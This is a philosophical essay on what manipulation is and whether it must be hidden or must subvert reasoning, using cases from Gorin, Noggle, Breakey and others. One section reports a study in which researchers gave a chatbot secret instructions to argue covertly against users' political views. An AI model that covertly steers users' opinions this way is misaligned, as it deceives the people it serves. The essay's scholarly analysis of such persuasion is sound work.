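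The obvious difficulty is that many manipulators have transparent intentions. A teenager who nags for a new phone plainly wants the phone, and teenagers who press a friend to smoke plainly want the friend to smoke. Noggle adds an example from the 1964 American presidential election, when Lyndon Johnson's campaign ran an advertisement showing a small child counting flowers just before a nuclear explosion, to insinuate that Barry Goldwater was likely to start a nuclear war. The advertisement is a standard example of manipulation, yet it was obviously meant to win votes.

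Whitfield sometimes retreats to a weaker requirement, that manipulators need only have plausible deniability about their intentions. Noggle replies that this still doesn't explain why our verdict on the advertisement should depend on whether its makers could have denied that they were after votes. It also raises new questions, such as who has to find the denial plausible and how plausible it has to be. Manipulators often have good reason to hide what they are doing, but so do car thieves, and concealment is not what makes something a theft.

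The retreat helps with some cases. Mike could say he was only being honest about how worried he and his wife would be, and Janice would find this hard to disprove. Deniability may be part of why guilt trips are so hard to confront. But the retreat can't help with the teenager, who would look ridiculous denying that she wanted the phone. It also weakens the connection between manipulation and loss of control. Janice may be quite certain of what her father is doing and take it fully into account. His ability to deny it makes it harder for her to hold him responsible, but it doesn't prevent her from weighing what he says.

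### Unnoticed and harmless

Hiddenness is not sufficient for manipulation either. Klenk gives the example of a nurse who assists at your operation and affects what happens to you without your noticing her, but does not manipulate you. He adds that defenders of the view claim only that hiddenness is necessary, and Susser and his co-authors can exclude the nurse because she does not try to conceal anything.

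Influences that people see but misunderstand are harder to classify. In a 2008 study by Jessica Nolan and colleagues, Californian households received door hangers urging them to save energy. Some messages appealed to the environment, future generations or saving money, while another reported that most neighbours were already saving energy. The message about the neighbours reduced electricity use the most, but people rated their neighbours' habits as the least important of their reasons for saving energy. They had read the message but did not understand how it affected them. On Ware's account, this ignorance would satisfy the main condition for manipulation, but a true statement hanging on someone's front door is not an obvious example of manipulation.

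Cass Sunstein asks what a manipulator has to hide. Cigarette packets in many countries carry gruesome pictures of diseased lungs. Susser and his co-authors think the government need not explain the psychology that makes the pictures effective, because smokers can easily guess that health officials are trying to put them off by informing and disgusting them. It would be different if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to introduce the pictures in the hope that smokers would take up drinking, because smokers would then be relying on a reasonable but false assumption.

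This is a sensible answer, but it changes what the target needs to know. In both cases, the smoker sees the same pictures, has the same facts about smoking, and understands equally well how her disgust works. Only the purpose differs, so the difference again lies in whose aims she is serving, not in how well she reasons.

### What the influencer would have to admit

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea hold that an influence is free of manipulation if the influencer offers reasons that she herself thinks support the choice, and means to give relevant and truthful information without hiding her intentions. They apply this test to influences that come without any explanation, many of which are nudges. Nudges steer people's choices by changing how options are presented, without removing options or changing incentives much. For example, a cafeteria manager might put salads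 at eye level because customers tend to pick what they see first. She offers customers no reasons, so on this view her arrangement is at least slightly manipulative.

Dowding and Oprea judge how manipulative it is for a manager to place healthy food at eye level by asking what she would say if she were completely honest. She would explain that people are more likely to choose food at eye level and that she wants them to eat healthily. She could probably say this without embarrassment, and most customers would not mind hearing it, so the manipulation is mild. If a supermarket instead sold its eye-level shelves to whichever manufacturer paid most, the honest explanation would be more awkward to give, and customers who heard it would be more likely to feel manipulated.

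The test seems a good guide to how much people could reasonably resent an influence, but it is a poor guide to how much control they lose. Suppose the cafeteria puts a salad at eye level for the sake of customers' health, and the supermarket puts the same salad at eye level because the salad company has paid. A distracted customer takes the salad in both places, for the same reasons and with the same attention. By this test, the manipulation is worse in the supermarket, but her reasoning is no worse there.

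Dowding and Oprea think the cafeteria would not be manipulating anyone if it posted a sign explaining the arrangement. But they accept that shoppers who know about paid shelf space may still feel its pull while trying to ignore it. A sign could thus remove the concealment without giving customers more control over what they choose.

### Telling people about the nudge

Researchers have studied whether defaults, the options that take effect if people do nothing, still influence people who know about them. In 2015, George Loewenstein and colleagues published an experiment on advance directives, the documents in which people state what treatment they would want if they became too ill to say. Participants completed a hypothetical directive with some options already selected. The researchers told them about the defaults either before or after they filled it in, and let them revise their decisions.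 The defaults still affected what people chose.

Hendrik Bruns and colleagues found much the same in a 2018 laboratory experiment in which participants could contribute money towards reducing carbon emissions. A default amount raised contributions. Telling participants about the default's possible influence, its purpose, or both did not significantly change its effect.

These results count against the view that defaults work only because people are unaware of them. In Strudler's terms, the chain of events seems to have its effect whether or not people know about it. The implications for control are less clear. Participants may have known about the default and wanted to set it aside, but been unable to. Or they may have taken it as a recommendation and, having no strong view of their own, been happy to follow it. In that case, disclosure gave them control, and they used it to do what they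 would have done anyway. We cannot tell from their choices alone which explanation is right. It would help to know whether people who disagreed with a default managed to depart from it once warned.

Knowing the source of a message can also make little difference. *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which over 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies, with labels attributing them to an AI system or a human expert. Most participants believed the labels, but the labels had no effect on how persuasive the messages were. This is weaker evidence about manipulation than the studies of defaults, because naming the author does not reveal a hidden purpose or explain how a message works. Readers may also have reasonably judged that a good argument is no worse for coming from a machine.

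### Eight weeks of covert argument

If manipulators get their power from concealment, a covert campaign should be more effective than an open attempt to change people's minds. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested both approaches on the same issue. They built a chatbot and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups.

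The chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the existing views of 1,422 people on universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. For those with no view, its side was chosen at random. It was to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes, and to argue its side in a sentence or two. Another 1,106 people used an ordinary version throughout. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but at the end of the eight weeks they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

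The covert campaign shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. The single open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have moved the vote about 1 percentage point in the intended direction and the open conversation 21 points. The estimate for the covert campaign is too uncertain to rule out no effect.

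Much of the difference arises because people received little covert argument. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations in the covert group, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it devoted a median of 54 words to it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But rarity explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that the effect on people who received at least one covert argument because of the instructions was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation.

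So the experiment does not compare the same argument with and without concealment. An earlier part of it suggests that concealment need not make persuasion weak. In the third week, the researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present it favourably or to give a balanced picture. The favourable version moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. Participants were not told about these instructions either, but the whole conversation was about social media. Covert persuasion may be difficult mainly because it is hard to say much about a topic without revealing the intent to persuade.

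People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to say their chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. The open group differed from the ordinary group about twelve times as much in how strongly they felt the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They must have had little doubt about what it was doing, and they changed their minds anyway, so recognising an attempt at persuasion is evidently not enough to stop it from working.

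A shift of 21 points does not show that people lost control. Someone who hears several good arguments and changes her mind has responded to reasons, and the shift could consist largely of such people. It could also include people who gave in to a confident manner or to a flood of claims they had no time to check. Measuring how far opinion moved is not enough to tell these cases apart. Similarly, the tiny effect of the covert campaign does not show that the people it did move kept their control. A small influence can still change a person's decision without her knowledge, as the wording about survival rates may do for the surgeon's patient.

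Users could read the chatbot's arguments on the screen and disagree with them, but the researchers concealed that it had instructions to take a particular side. A user who found the case for basic income convincing may have assessed it well while unknowingly serving someone else's plan. To find out whether she also lost rational control, we would have to know whether the arguments were sound and how she came to accept them. Telling her about the instructions would not answer either question.

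## Whether manipulation must subvert the target's reasoning

People can notice a manipulative influence and still reason worse because of it. Janice may understand what her father is doing when he tells her how frightened he will be, and still give her guilt more weight than it should have. So one can hold that manipulation always damages reasoning without claiming that it is always hidden. Gorin calls this position the Bypass or Subvert View, on which an influence is manipulation only if it bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Hindering just one of these capacities, such as the ability to revise one's beliefs or to act on one's own judgement, would count as subverting them.

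Gorin argues that the view is false on any reading of those two verbs. He starts with the strictest reading and loosens it each time he finds a case of manipulation it doesn't cover. His final cases are manipulators who offer their targets only good reasons and sound arguments. The looser readings also imply a milder loss of control, so it matters which reading, if any, is true of all manipulation.

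### Interfering with someone's thinking

In the case Gorin calls Election, a presidential candidate needs the support of religious conservatives. He quotes Scripture whenever he promotes his platform, although he doubts that God exists or that Scripture is true. Some religious conservatives vote for him largely because of the quotations, and Gorin finds it plausible that the candidate has manipulated them. But he has not bypassed their rational capacities. He is counting on them to take the quotations as a sign that he is like them and infer that they have a reason to vote for him, and his plan works only if they do.

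Election refutes only the claim that manipulation must bypass reasoning. The candidate wants people to vote in a way they probably would not if they knew more about him, and it is natural to say that he engages their reasoning in order to subvert it. Whether that reply succeeds depends on what it means to subvert someone's reasoning.

Subverting the target's reasoning might mean actively interfering with it, by directly producing a psychological state that is incompatible with the proper working of the target's rational capacities. In Theater, an example Gorin takes from Eric Cave, you have talked a reluctant friend into coming to the opening of a play. Halfway there, he sets off your compulsion to check the stove. You turn back and you both miss the play, as he intended. You had presumably thought it over before deciding to go, and the compulsion stops you from acting on that decision.

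In Legislation, officials want to pass a law that will strengthen their hold on power and enrich their patrons. They use a compliant media to frighten the public, then present the bill as a security measure, and it passes with little opposition. Frightened citizens give too much weight to anything that promises safety, so they judge the bill badly, although they may act consistently on that judgement.

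### Ninety survive, ten die

Some manipulators don't need to interfere, because their targets already have a weakness they can exploit. In Gorin's example, Futile Treatment, Ms Jackson is ninety and very ill, and her doctor, Dr Rasmussin, expects her to live no more than six months. One of her lesser ailments is curable, but the treatment is expensive and scarce, and if she received it, a younger or healthier patient would go without. Dr Rasmussin does not intend to give it to her. Ms Jackson insists on it because she thinks no treatment that might improve her health or extend her life is futile.

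A doctor does not want to hurt his patient by saying what he thinks, so he chooses his statistic carefully. He could truthfully tell her that 90% of patients who receive the treatment survive. Instead he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10% do not. She decides the treatment is too risky, "refuses" it, and continues to think well of him.

A 90 percent survival rate and a 10 percent death rate describe the same outcomes, and anyone who hears one can work out the other by subtraction. Gorin assumes that Ms Jackson would have gone on demanding the treatment if she had heard the survival rate, so the wording alone changes her mind. Dr Rasmussin has exploited a flaw in how people handle such numbers, without making her unable to deliberate. If he has manipulated her, as Gorin thinks, then manipulation does not require active interference.

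Psychologists call this flaw the framing effect. Gorin takes it from Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who cite a 1993 article on patients' decisions by Donald Redelmeier, Paul Rozin and Daniel Kahneman. In the best-known experiment, published in 1982, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. About 10% of patients died during or soon after surgery and none during radiation, but surgery gave a better chance of living another five years. When the researchers gave the figures as survival rates, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when they gave the same figures as death rates. The doctors were no less susceptible than the patients.

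A later Cochrane review of 35 studies, published in 2011, concluded that the framing of health messages has little, if any, consistent effect on people's behaviour, so a real Ms Jackson might well have stuck to her demand. But Gorin is attacking a claim about all manipulation, so he needs only one case in which the wording works.

Some defenders of nudges would deny that Dr Rasmussin manipulates anyone, since doctors have to present the numbers one way or the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies with the example of a man travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers cannot help bumping into one another. He uses the crowding to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. He is not excused just because some bumping was inevitable, and the same is true of a doctor who has to choose some wording and picks one to exploit a bias.

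A better reply for a defender of the active-interference reading is that hearing about deaths may frighten Ms Jackson, in which case Dr Rasmussin has done on a small scale what the officials do in Legislation. Whether this is right depends on how framing works. Even if the reply is right, Gorin could switch to a bias that involves no strong feeling, such as people's tendency to leave a default option in place.

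Ms Jackson may instead be reasoning well. A patient can sensibly take a doctor who dwells on deaths to be advising against the treatment, and Dr Rasmussin does oppose it. But she would assume that he is worried about the risk to her, when he is really worried about wasting scarce resources. In that case, she is misled by a false belief about her doctor, not by a mistake about the numbers.

The framing also makes no difference to whether she gets the treatment. As Gorin notes, Dr Rasmussin was never offering it, so she had nothing to refuse. She had lost any say over her treatment before he spoke. He manipulates her into agreeing with his plan and remaining on good terms with him.

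### Manipulation that serves the target's own ends

To cover Futile Treatment, Gorin redefines subversion in terms of the purpose of rational capacities. On the narrow-purpose reading, their function is to help people achieve their own ends, given the beliefs, values and preferences they already have. A manipulator subverts these capacities by changing someone's behaviour through a process that stops the capacities from fulfilling this function, whether or not the manipulator created the obstacle. This reading covers Futile Treatment because Ms Jackson wants the best possible chance of living longer, and the wording leads her to turn down something that would improve her health. It also covers Theater and Legislation.

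In one of Gorin's two counterexamples, a severely depressed patient struggles to make a decision that her own considered judgement supports, and her doctor uses the framing effect to get her to make it. Her depression prevents her rational capacities from functioning properly, and the doctor's wording partly substitutes for them. Gorin calls the framing effect "a kind of proxy" for those capacities.

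People may object that a doctor who does this isn't manipulating her patient, because she does nothing wrong. Gorin agrees that she does nothing wrong but thinks she is still manipulating the patient. In his view, manipulation need not be even slightly wrong if the target is not responding well enough to reasons and the manipulator steers her towards something well supported from the target's own point of view.

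This case is not decisive. The patient gets the result that her reasoning would have produced, but her reasoning does not produce it, so a defender of the view could say that the doctor partly bypasses her capacities. Gorin counts capacities as bypassed only if they play no part at all, but the view's defenders do not have to accept that standard. If they reject it, they have to explain why a cheerful tone of voice, which may also move a depressed patient towards the right decision, does not partly bypass her capacities too.

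In Gorin's other counterexample, Lucrative Suicide, Jacques has concluded after long reflection that life would have no meaning without God and that he would then have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending him to accept their conclusion and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts their conclusion and kills himself.

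Jacques deliberates calmly and acts on his own judgement about what he has most reason to do. James does not frighten him, wear him down or exploit a bias. Jacques's action follows from his new conclusion and what he already believed, so on the narrow-purpose reading his capacities have served their purpose.

### Manipulating people with good reasons

One could argue that Jacques's reasoning did fail him. Perhaps he should never have believed that a life without God is meaningless, or that suicide is the right response to a meaningless life. Perhaps nobody should take so drastic a step because of an abstract metaphysical argument. On the wide-purpose reading, the function of rational capacities is to guide people towards what they really have reason to do, whether or not they recognise those reasons. On this reading, James subverts Jacques's capacities by exploiting his mistakes about what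 gives life meaning.

The wide-purpose reading resembles the definitions of Claudia Mills and Robert Noggle, in which manipulators lead people towards bad reasons or inappropriate attitudes. Gorin objects that manipulators care whether a reason works, not whether it is good. Good reasons often work best, so we should expect some manipulators to use them, and he gives two examples.

In Trust Me, someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months but doubts you will believe it. To win your trust, he spends the time until then giving you sensible advice, making sound arguments and true statements that are easy to check, and criticising people who lie. Just before the two months are up, he has to leave the country for good, and he never tells the lie. Gorin thinks that if you read this man's journal a year later, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you, even though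 all he did was help you form true beliefs and make good decisions.

In Global Warming, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about cutting greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she will lose if she openly makes this the central part of her platform, so she consults polling experts, adopts the most popular position on everything except emissions, argues persuasively for these positions and wins. Once in office, she begins to aggressively carry out environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin thinks that Green acted manipulatively even if the popular policies were also the right ones, and the voters were therefore responding to good arguments for good policies.

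If Gorin is right about either case, a manipulator can leave the target's reasoning intact. But his conclusion assumes that the target's reasoning is intact if every reason the manipulator offers is a good one, which overlooks what the manipulator leaves out.

### Leaving out the other side

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) examines manipulators who rely on omission. In one example, Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, is discussing the ethics of abortion with Bob. She knows facts about foetal development that Bob would probably take as a reason to be wary of her position. She thinks these facts, though true, would mislead him, so she does not mention them and gives him accurate and relevant reasons for a conclusion she sincerely believes.

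Breakey calls this "rational manipulation". He defines it by five conditions, which are individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

1. The persuader aims to convince someone of a thesis.
2. The persuader believes that the thesis is true and rationally justified.
3. The persuader knows of accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against the thesis.
4. The persuader deliberately leaves this information out, for fear that it would mislead the other person.
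5. The other person has no compelling reason to expect this.

Many one-sided arguments fail one of these conditions. If Anna has only five minutes and uses them for what she considers the most important points, she is not suppressing anything. The same is true if she skips the facts because she wants a good discussion without red herrings and does not mind what Bob concludes. If she leaves them out knowing that Bob has already heard them, he can raise them himself. People generally know that lawyers and salespeople argue for one side, so they can allow for it or seek information elsewhere. Breakey thinks that trouble often arises where expectations conflict. For example, someone whose best friend sells cars may expect frank advice but get a sales pitch.

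Breakey holds that Anna controls Bob's thinking even though she gives him only true reasons. She predicts how he would reason from each piece of information, selects what he hears accordingly, and intends him not to notice. Breakey writes that she "plays him like a puppet". Bob also has no easy defence. Shoppers who suspect that a catchy jingle or an attractive model has swayed them can stop and think again, but if Bob thinks again, he will still be using the evidence that Anna chose for him.

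Breakey thinks Anna harms Bob in other ways even if she is right about abortion. Bob does not know the full case for or against his belief, so he may give it up when he comes across the facts she withheld. He has also lost the chance to make a mistake, discover it and learn from it. In terms Breakey borrows from David Godden, Anna may have improved Bob's epistemic situation (how accurate his beliefs are) while weakening his epistemic agency (his ability to get things right for himself). Anna may also be wrong, because people tend to overestimate their own rationality, including people who think that others cannot cope with the evidence.

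Breakey argues that Anna fails to respect Bob's autonomy in three ways. Bob agreed to a discussion, but not to one in which she hid facts he would have considered relevant. She treats his reasoning as a problem to work around instead of explaining why she thinks those facts are misleading. And she takes over a judgement that was his to make, so the decisions he bases on it are less his own.

Nevertheless, it is rather strong to say that Anna controls Bob's thinking. She affects the material he has to work with, but he still does the thinking. He could find her arguments weak, or look up foetal development that evening. How much control she has depends on how well she can predict him and how likely he is to learn the facts from someone else. A parent who chooses all of a child's books has far more of this control than a friend in a single conversation. Breakey does not object to most such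 choices by parents and teachers, because children have a weaker claim to decide for themselves and good teaching eventually makes them better able to do so.

Anna's omission subverts Bob's rational capacities on the narrow-purpose reading. He presumably wants to make up his mind on all the evidence he would consider relevant, and she prevents that. On the wide-purpose reading, it depends on whether she is right that the facts would have misled him. If she is, she guides him towards the conclusion that the reasons support by withholding them.

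Jacques may have a similar complaint. James gives him the strongest arguments against God's existence, and nothing in the story suggests that he also gives him the strongest replies. If James knows of good replies and conceals them, he too is controlling the evidence, and Jacques's reasoning is less exemplary than it seemed. Gorin could fix this by having James present both sides fairly, confident that the atheist's case will win. James's motive would be just as vile, but it would be much less clear that he was manipulating Jacques.

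### Do Gorin's counterexamples work?

You suffer no harm in Trust Me, so one could say that the plotter only prepared to manipulate you, just as a burglar who buys a ladder and then breaks his leg has only prepared to burgle a house. This seems right for the decisions you made on his advice. If he persuaded you to have your brakes checked, you went because they were worn, and he did not care whether you went. The objection is less convincing for your trust in him, which he wanted and spent two months winning. If this was manipulation, it was complete before he left. Gorin counts both your trust and your good decisions as products of manipulation, but his argument only requires that your trust was.

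However, trusting the plotter was a mistake. To trust someone is partly to have a belief about what he would do, and this man would have lied to you if he had stayed. Gorin denies that the trust was mistaken, because the only reason to withhold it was the coming lie, which the plotter never gets to tell. But a bank that hires a cashier who is planning to rob it has misjudged him, even if he dies the night before the robbery.

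Your mistake came from reasoning well. Two months of true statements and sensible advice are normally good evidence of honesty, and the plotter supplied them because he knew you would treat them that way. He did not actively interfere with your thinking or exploit a bias. Whether he subverted your rational capacities depends on whether capacities that work properly but still give you a false answer have failed in their function. Gorin himself says that manipulators who exploit a target's false beliefs can fairly be said to subvert the target's capacities. It would be odd if exploiting a false belief counted as subversion but deliberately creating one did not.

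The voters in Global Warming also seem to have a false belief. Gorin does not say exactly what Green tells them about emissions. If she hides her plans, they are wrong about what she will do. If she mentions them in passing, voters may be right about that but not realise that it is her only reason for seeking office. An election decides who will hold power, so voters need to know what a candidate will do with it, and they cannot work that out from the merits of her popular policies. Most of Green's voters oppose her environmental policies, and many would presumably have voted for someone else if they had known how much these mattered to her. The same feature made it natural to say that the candidate in Election subverts his voters' reasoning, so if it counts against him, it should also count against Green.

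Breakey's fifth condition suggests a defence of Green. Voters know that politicians emphasise what is popular, so perhaps they should have expected her tactics. But expecting a candidate to present her policies in the best light is different from expecting her to run on policies she does not care about in order to pursue one that most of her supporters reject. A cynical electorate might expect even that, in which case her tactics would mislead fewer people and look less like manipulation.

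Gorin could change the story so that Green's climate policy is also right and electing her is the best thing the voters could do. The voters would then have done what they had most reason to do, so the case would count against the wide-purpose reading even if they were wrong about her. But it would not count against the narrow-purpose reading, because they would still have helped elect someone who will do what they oppose.

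### What remains of the view

Lucrative Suicide is a counterexample only to the narrow-purpose reading, and Global Warming, at least as revised, only to the wide-purpose one. Defenders of the Bypass or Subvert View could therefore combine the two readings and say that manipulation must hinder people either in pursuing their own ends or in doing what they really have reason to do. Neither case refutes this combined view. The case of the depressed patient might still refute it, but only if her doctor does not even partly bypass her capacities. Trust Me might as well, but only if causing someone to misjudge a person's honesty does not count as subversion.

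Even if these replies succeed, the active-interference reading is false, because Futile Treatment does not depend on anything concealed in Trust Me or Global Warming. The narrow-purpose and wide-purpose readings are also false on their own. Only the combined reading survives, and only if deceiving people about one's plans counts as subverting their reasoning.

That is a weak sense of "subvert". A tourist who follows an out-of-date map to a hotel that has closed has reasoned from a false belief, but nobody would say that her rational capacities were out of order or that she had lost control of her actions. If "subvert" covers cases in which capacities work perfectly on misleading evidence, the argument that manipulated people lose rational control fails as it stands. People manipulated in this way exercise their rational agency as fully as the tourist does. They have lost an accurate picture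 of their situation, and may fail to get what they want because of it, but this is different from your loss in Theater, where you can't act on your own decision.

Loosening the word "bypass" creates a similar problem. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, points out that if bypassing reason means only escaping conscious deliberation, a great deal of harmless influence does it too. People often accept information at face value once they consider its source credible. They also use mental shortcuts, such as favouring a name they recognise, which is rational when the names they recognise tend to be the right answers. Bypassing in this loose sense could still be necessary for all manipulation, but it would do little to explain what sets manipulation apart.

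The combined reading may also not cover some cases. Daphne gives Gabby sensible reasons to move from one option to the next, and Gabby ends up with something she was content with from the start. If Gabby never considers what Daphne intends, she need not have any false belief about it. The martini drinker whose friends post articles about calories learns true facts and does what she already thought she should. If Gabby and the drinker are manipulated, their cases are better counterexamples than Trust Me. A defender of the view has to deny that they are manipulated or say that ignorance of another person's plan is itself a defect in reasoning. The second option would make nearly everyone's reasoning defective nearly all the time.

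The table sets out what the targets keep in the cases from Gorin and Breakey.

| Case | Choice | Rational control | Ease of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | Kept | Voters reason well from a false belief about the candidate | Easy |
| Theater | Kept, unless the compulsion is irresistible | Lost: you do not act on your own judgement | Hard |
| Legislation | Kept | Reduced by fear | Harder while the fear lasts |
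| Futile Treatment | Ms Jackson decides, but her decision changes nothing about her treatment | Reduced by the wording | Easy |
| Depressed patient | Kept | Already reduced by illness, though the decision fits her considered judgement | Probably easy |
| Lucrative Suicide | Kept | Kept, if James conceals no good replies | Jacques could have rejected the arguments |
| Trust Me | Kept | Kept, apart from a false belief about whom to trust | Easy |
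| Global Warming | Kept | Kept in judging the policies, but not in judging the candidate if she misleads voters | Easy |
| Anna and Bob | Kept | Bob reasons well from evidence that Anna selected | Easy |

The only loss of control common to all these cases is that someone else controls the target. Each manipulator has a plan that involves the target's decision or attitude, and the target has no say in whether to be part of it. But an honest candidate who wins votes by open argument also has a plan that depends on what voters decide, and she manipulates nobody. If manipulation requires control by another, there must be some difference between relying on people's judgement and using it, and the quality of the reasons offered is not enough to distinguish the two.

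## Accounts on which manipulation uses the target's reasoning

Joseph Raz remarks that manipulation, unlike coercion, perverts how people decide without changing their options. This suggests one way in which using people's judgement might differ from relying on it. A robber who demands your wallet changes what will happen if you keep it, but you may still reason faultlessly about the new situation. When Irving exaggerates the advantages of X, Tonya's options stay as good as they were, but she no longer compares them accurately.

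Raz's claim that manipulation does not interfere with a person's options does not hold for every tactic. Irving's threat to sulk makes Y a worse option, and Smith leaves the admitting officer with no workable alternative by climbing the water tower. Raz's idea that manipulation perverts the way a person decides is more promising, but it needs a standard for when a way of deciding has gone wrong.

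In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle considers the view that manipulators introduce non-rational influences into someone's deliberation, but he finds it too broad. It would count a film about a fatal crash as manipulative, since the film may persuade drivers to put their phones away without telling them anything new. It would also count asking someone how they would feel in another person's place, which appeals to feelings at least as much as to facts. We could call some of these influences rational, but then we would need to know which appeals to emotion are manipulative, which is close to the original question.

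### Inducing a fault

In a 1995 article on politics, Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators try to change people's beliefs and desires by knowingly using "bad reasons, disguised as good, or faulty arguments, disguised as sound". The candidate who quotes Scripture without believing it fits this description because he gives voters a false reason to support him, that he shares their faith.

Noggle's 1996 definition covers more than reasons. He holds that to act manipulatively is to try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is on something that matters little to the choice. Noggle compares these states to levers, which the manipulator moves away from their ideal settings. Definitions of this kind are called trickery accounts because they extend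 the idea of tricking someone into a false belief to other faulty states of mind.

Shakespeare's Iago is the best case for trickery accounts. He gives Othello false beliefs about his wife, suspicions that the evidence does not support, and a jealousy out of proportion to anything she has done. Trickery accounts explain why these all belong to one campaign of manipulation. They also handle the crash film well. If drivers fear texting at the wheel less than they should, the film moves their fear towards its ideal setting. Officials who frighten the public to pass a self-serving law move the public's fear away from its ideal setting.

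Anne Barnhill and Jason Hanna have proposed variations. Barnhill requires that the influence be direct, and that the target fall short "in ways typically not in her self-interest" or probably not in her interest on this occasion. Because of the word "typically", her definition could still apply to a friend who flatters a nervous speaker into overconfidence, which may improve the speech but usually serves people badly. Hanna suggests that at least some types of manipulation intentionally use non-rational means that "affect the target's deliberation for the worse". He focuses on damage to the process of deciding, rather than on the state of mind that the manipulator tries to produce, as Noggle does.

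In *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation*, Gorin objects that Mills's definition leaves out manipulators who give no reasons. Suppose a man wants a woman who has recently quit smoking to start again, so he smokes in front of her, leaves cigarettes where she will find them and makes her life stressful. He offers her no argument for smoking, and she presumably doesn't think there is one. Noggle's definition can cover this case, because a craving that she has good reason to reject is a faulty desire.

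Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers harder cases. One politician makes sexist comments to enrage his opponents, expecting their anger to put off undecided voters. The plan works, but anger is a reasonable response to sexist comments. Another politician, who cares nothing for the environment, wins office by giving good arguments for protecting it. Her voters accept a true conclusion for good reasons. Noggle could say that they broke a rule against acting on insincere influences. But Klenk points out that manipulating people would then mean something close to getting them to break a rule against being manipulated, which is circular.

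These cases are not decisive. The angry opponents may be attending too much to the insult and too little to how their reaction will look, which would be a fault on Noggle's definition. The second politician's voters seem to be wrong about what she cares about, as Green's voters were. Klenk also objects that manipulators need not aim at a fault. For example, a school cafeteria manager who puts the salad first wants pupils to eat well, and any flaw in how they choose is only a side effect. But the manager's plan depends on pupils giving an item's position more weight than it deserves. That flaw is therefore his means, and people intend their means as well as their ends.

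Tactics such as nagging are a more serious problem. Klenk describes Taylor, who hates drinking but lives cheaply in a fraternity house where everyone drinks. Taylor joins in because he thinks he must to keep his room. He may be right, and he still hates drinking. Noggle's 2025 Mistake Account tries to cover such cases by treating surrender to manipulative pressure as a form of akrasia.

### By whose standards?

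What the manipulator considers a fault may not actually be one, and accounts differ on whether it must be. Noggle's 1996 definition, modelled on lying, uses the manipulator's standards. Mills's account is similar, since her manipulators know that their reasons are bad. Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea's *Suitable Reason* condition, from *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), also concerns what the influencer thinks of the reasons offered. Hanna, by contrast, holds that the fault must be real.

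The two standards lead to different conclusions about Mike, who talks his daughter Janice out of a trip to New York by making her feel extremely guilty. Her guilt is appropriate by his own standards, so on Noggle's definition he doesn't manipulate her. If so much guilt is in fact unreasonable, we can say by an objective standard that he does. Barnhill suspects that our ordinary use of the word "manipulate" is inconsistent on this point.

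Altering one of Gorin's cases gives the opposite result. David and Jack are both interested in Susan. Jack, a committed Catholic, prefers to date other Catholics, and David knows that Susan is Catholic. David recently saw her enter a synagogue, where she was meeting the rabbi about a charity event. He tells Jack only that he saw her there, hoping that Jack will think she is Jewish and lose interest, and Jack does. Now suppose that, unknown to David, Susan has just converted to Judaism. Jack's new belief is true, so it is not faulty by an objective standard. But it is false by David's standards, and he has manipulated Jack as he planned.

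A trickery account therefore requires an actual defect in the target only if it uses the objective standard. On the other version, the manipulator has to intend a defect, but his plan can succeed and leave the target's beliefs and feelings without defects.

Some manipulators may have no view about whether they are inducing a fault. Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, describes a television minister who has preached for ten years that the world may end any day, and who advertises emergency rations, shelters and weapons on the same programme. She may be lying, or she may never have asked herself whether any of it is true. Dunstan defends the trickery account but would extend it to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by people who do not care whether what they say is true. This seems right about the minister, but it shifts the account's emphasis from the fault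 the manipulator means to produce to how little she cares whether she produces one.

### Reasoning well from false evidence

In Gorin's original version of the story, Susan is still Catholic and David's remark misleads Jack. But Jack reasons sensibly, since most people who visit synagogues are Jewish. Whether he has lost any rational control depends on whether false evidence damages a person's reasoning or only gives them a false premise to reason from.

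Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, restates his 2018 distinction between manipulation, which interferes with the workings, or "form", of someone's judgement, and deception, which interferes with its content by supplying false input. In one of his examples, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm. Customers wrongly come to believe that these pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen concludes that the company has manipulated them without deceiving them, because it has asserted nothing false.

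Cohen also thinks that people can deceive without manipulating. A passer-by asks a man in a foul mood whether the street leads to the market. The man knows that it does, but he wants to avoid a conversation, so he answers, "No clue!" Cohen points out that the man pays no attention to how the passer-by thinks and has no plan in which the passer-by plays a part. Misleading someone without lying usually takes more planning. David had to predict what Jack would conclude from a true remark, and Cohen regards this kind of planning as typical of manipulators.

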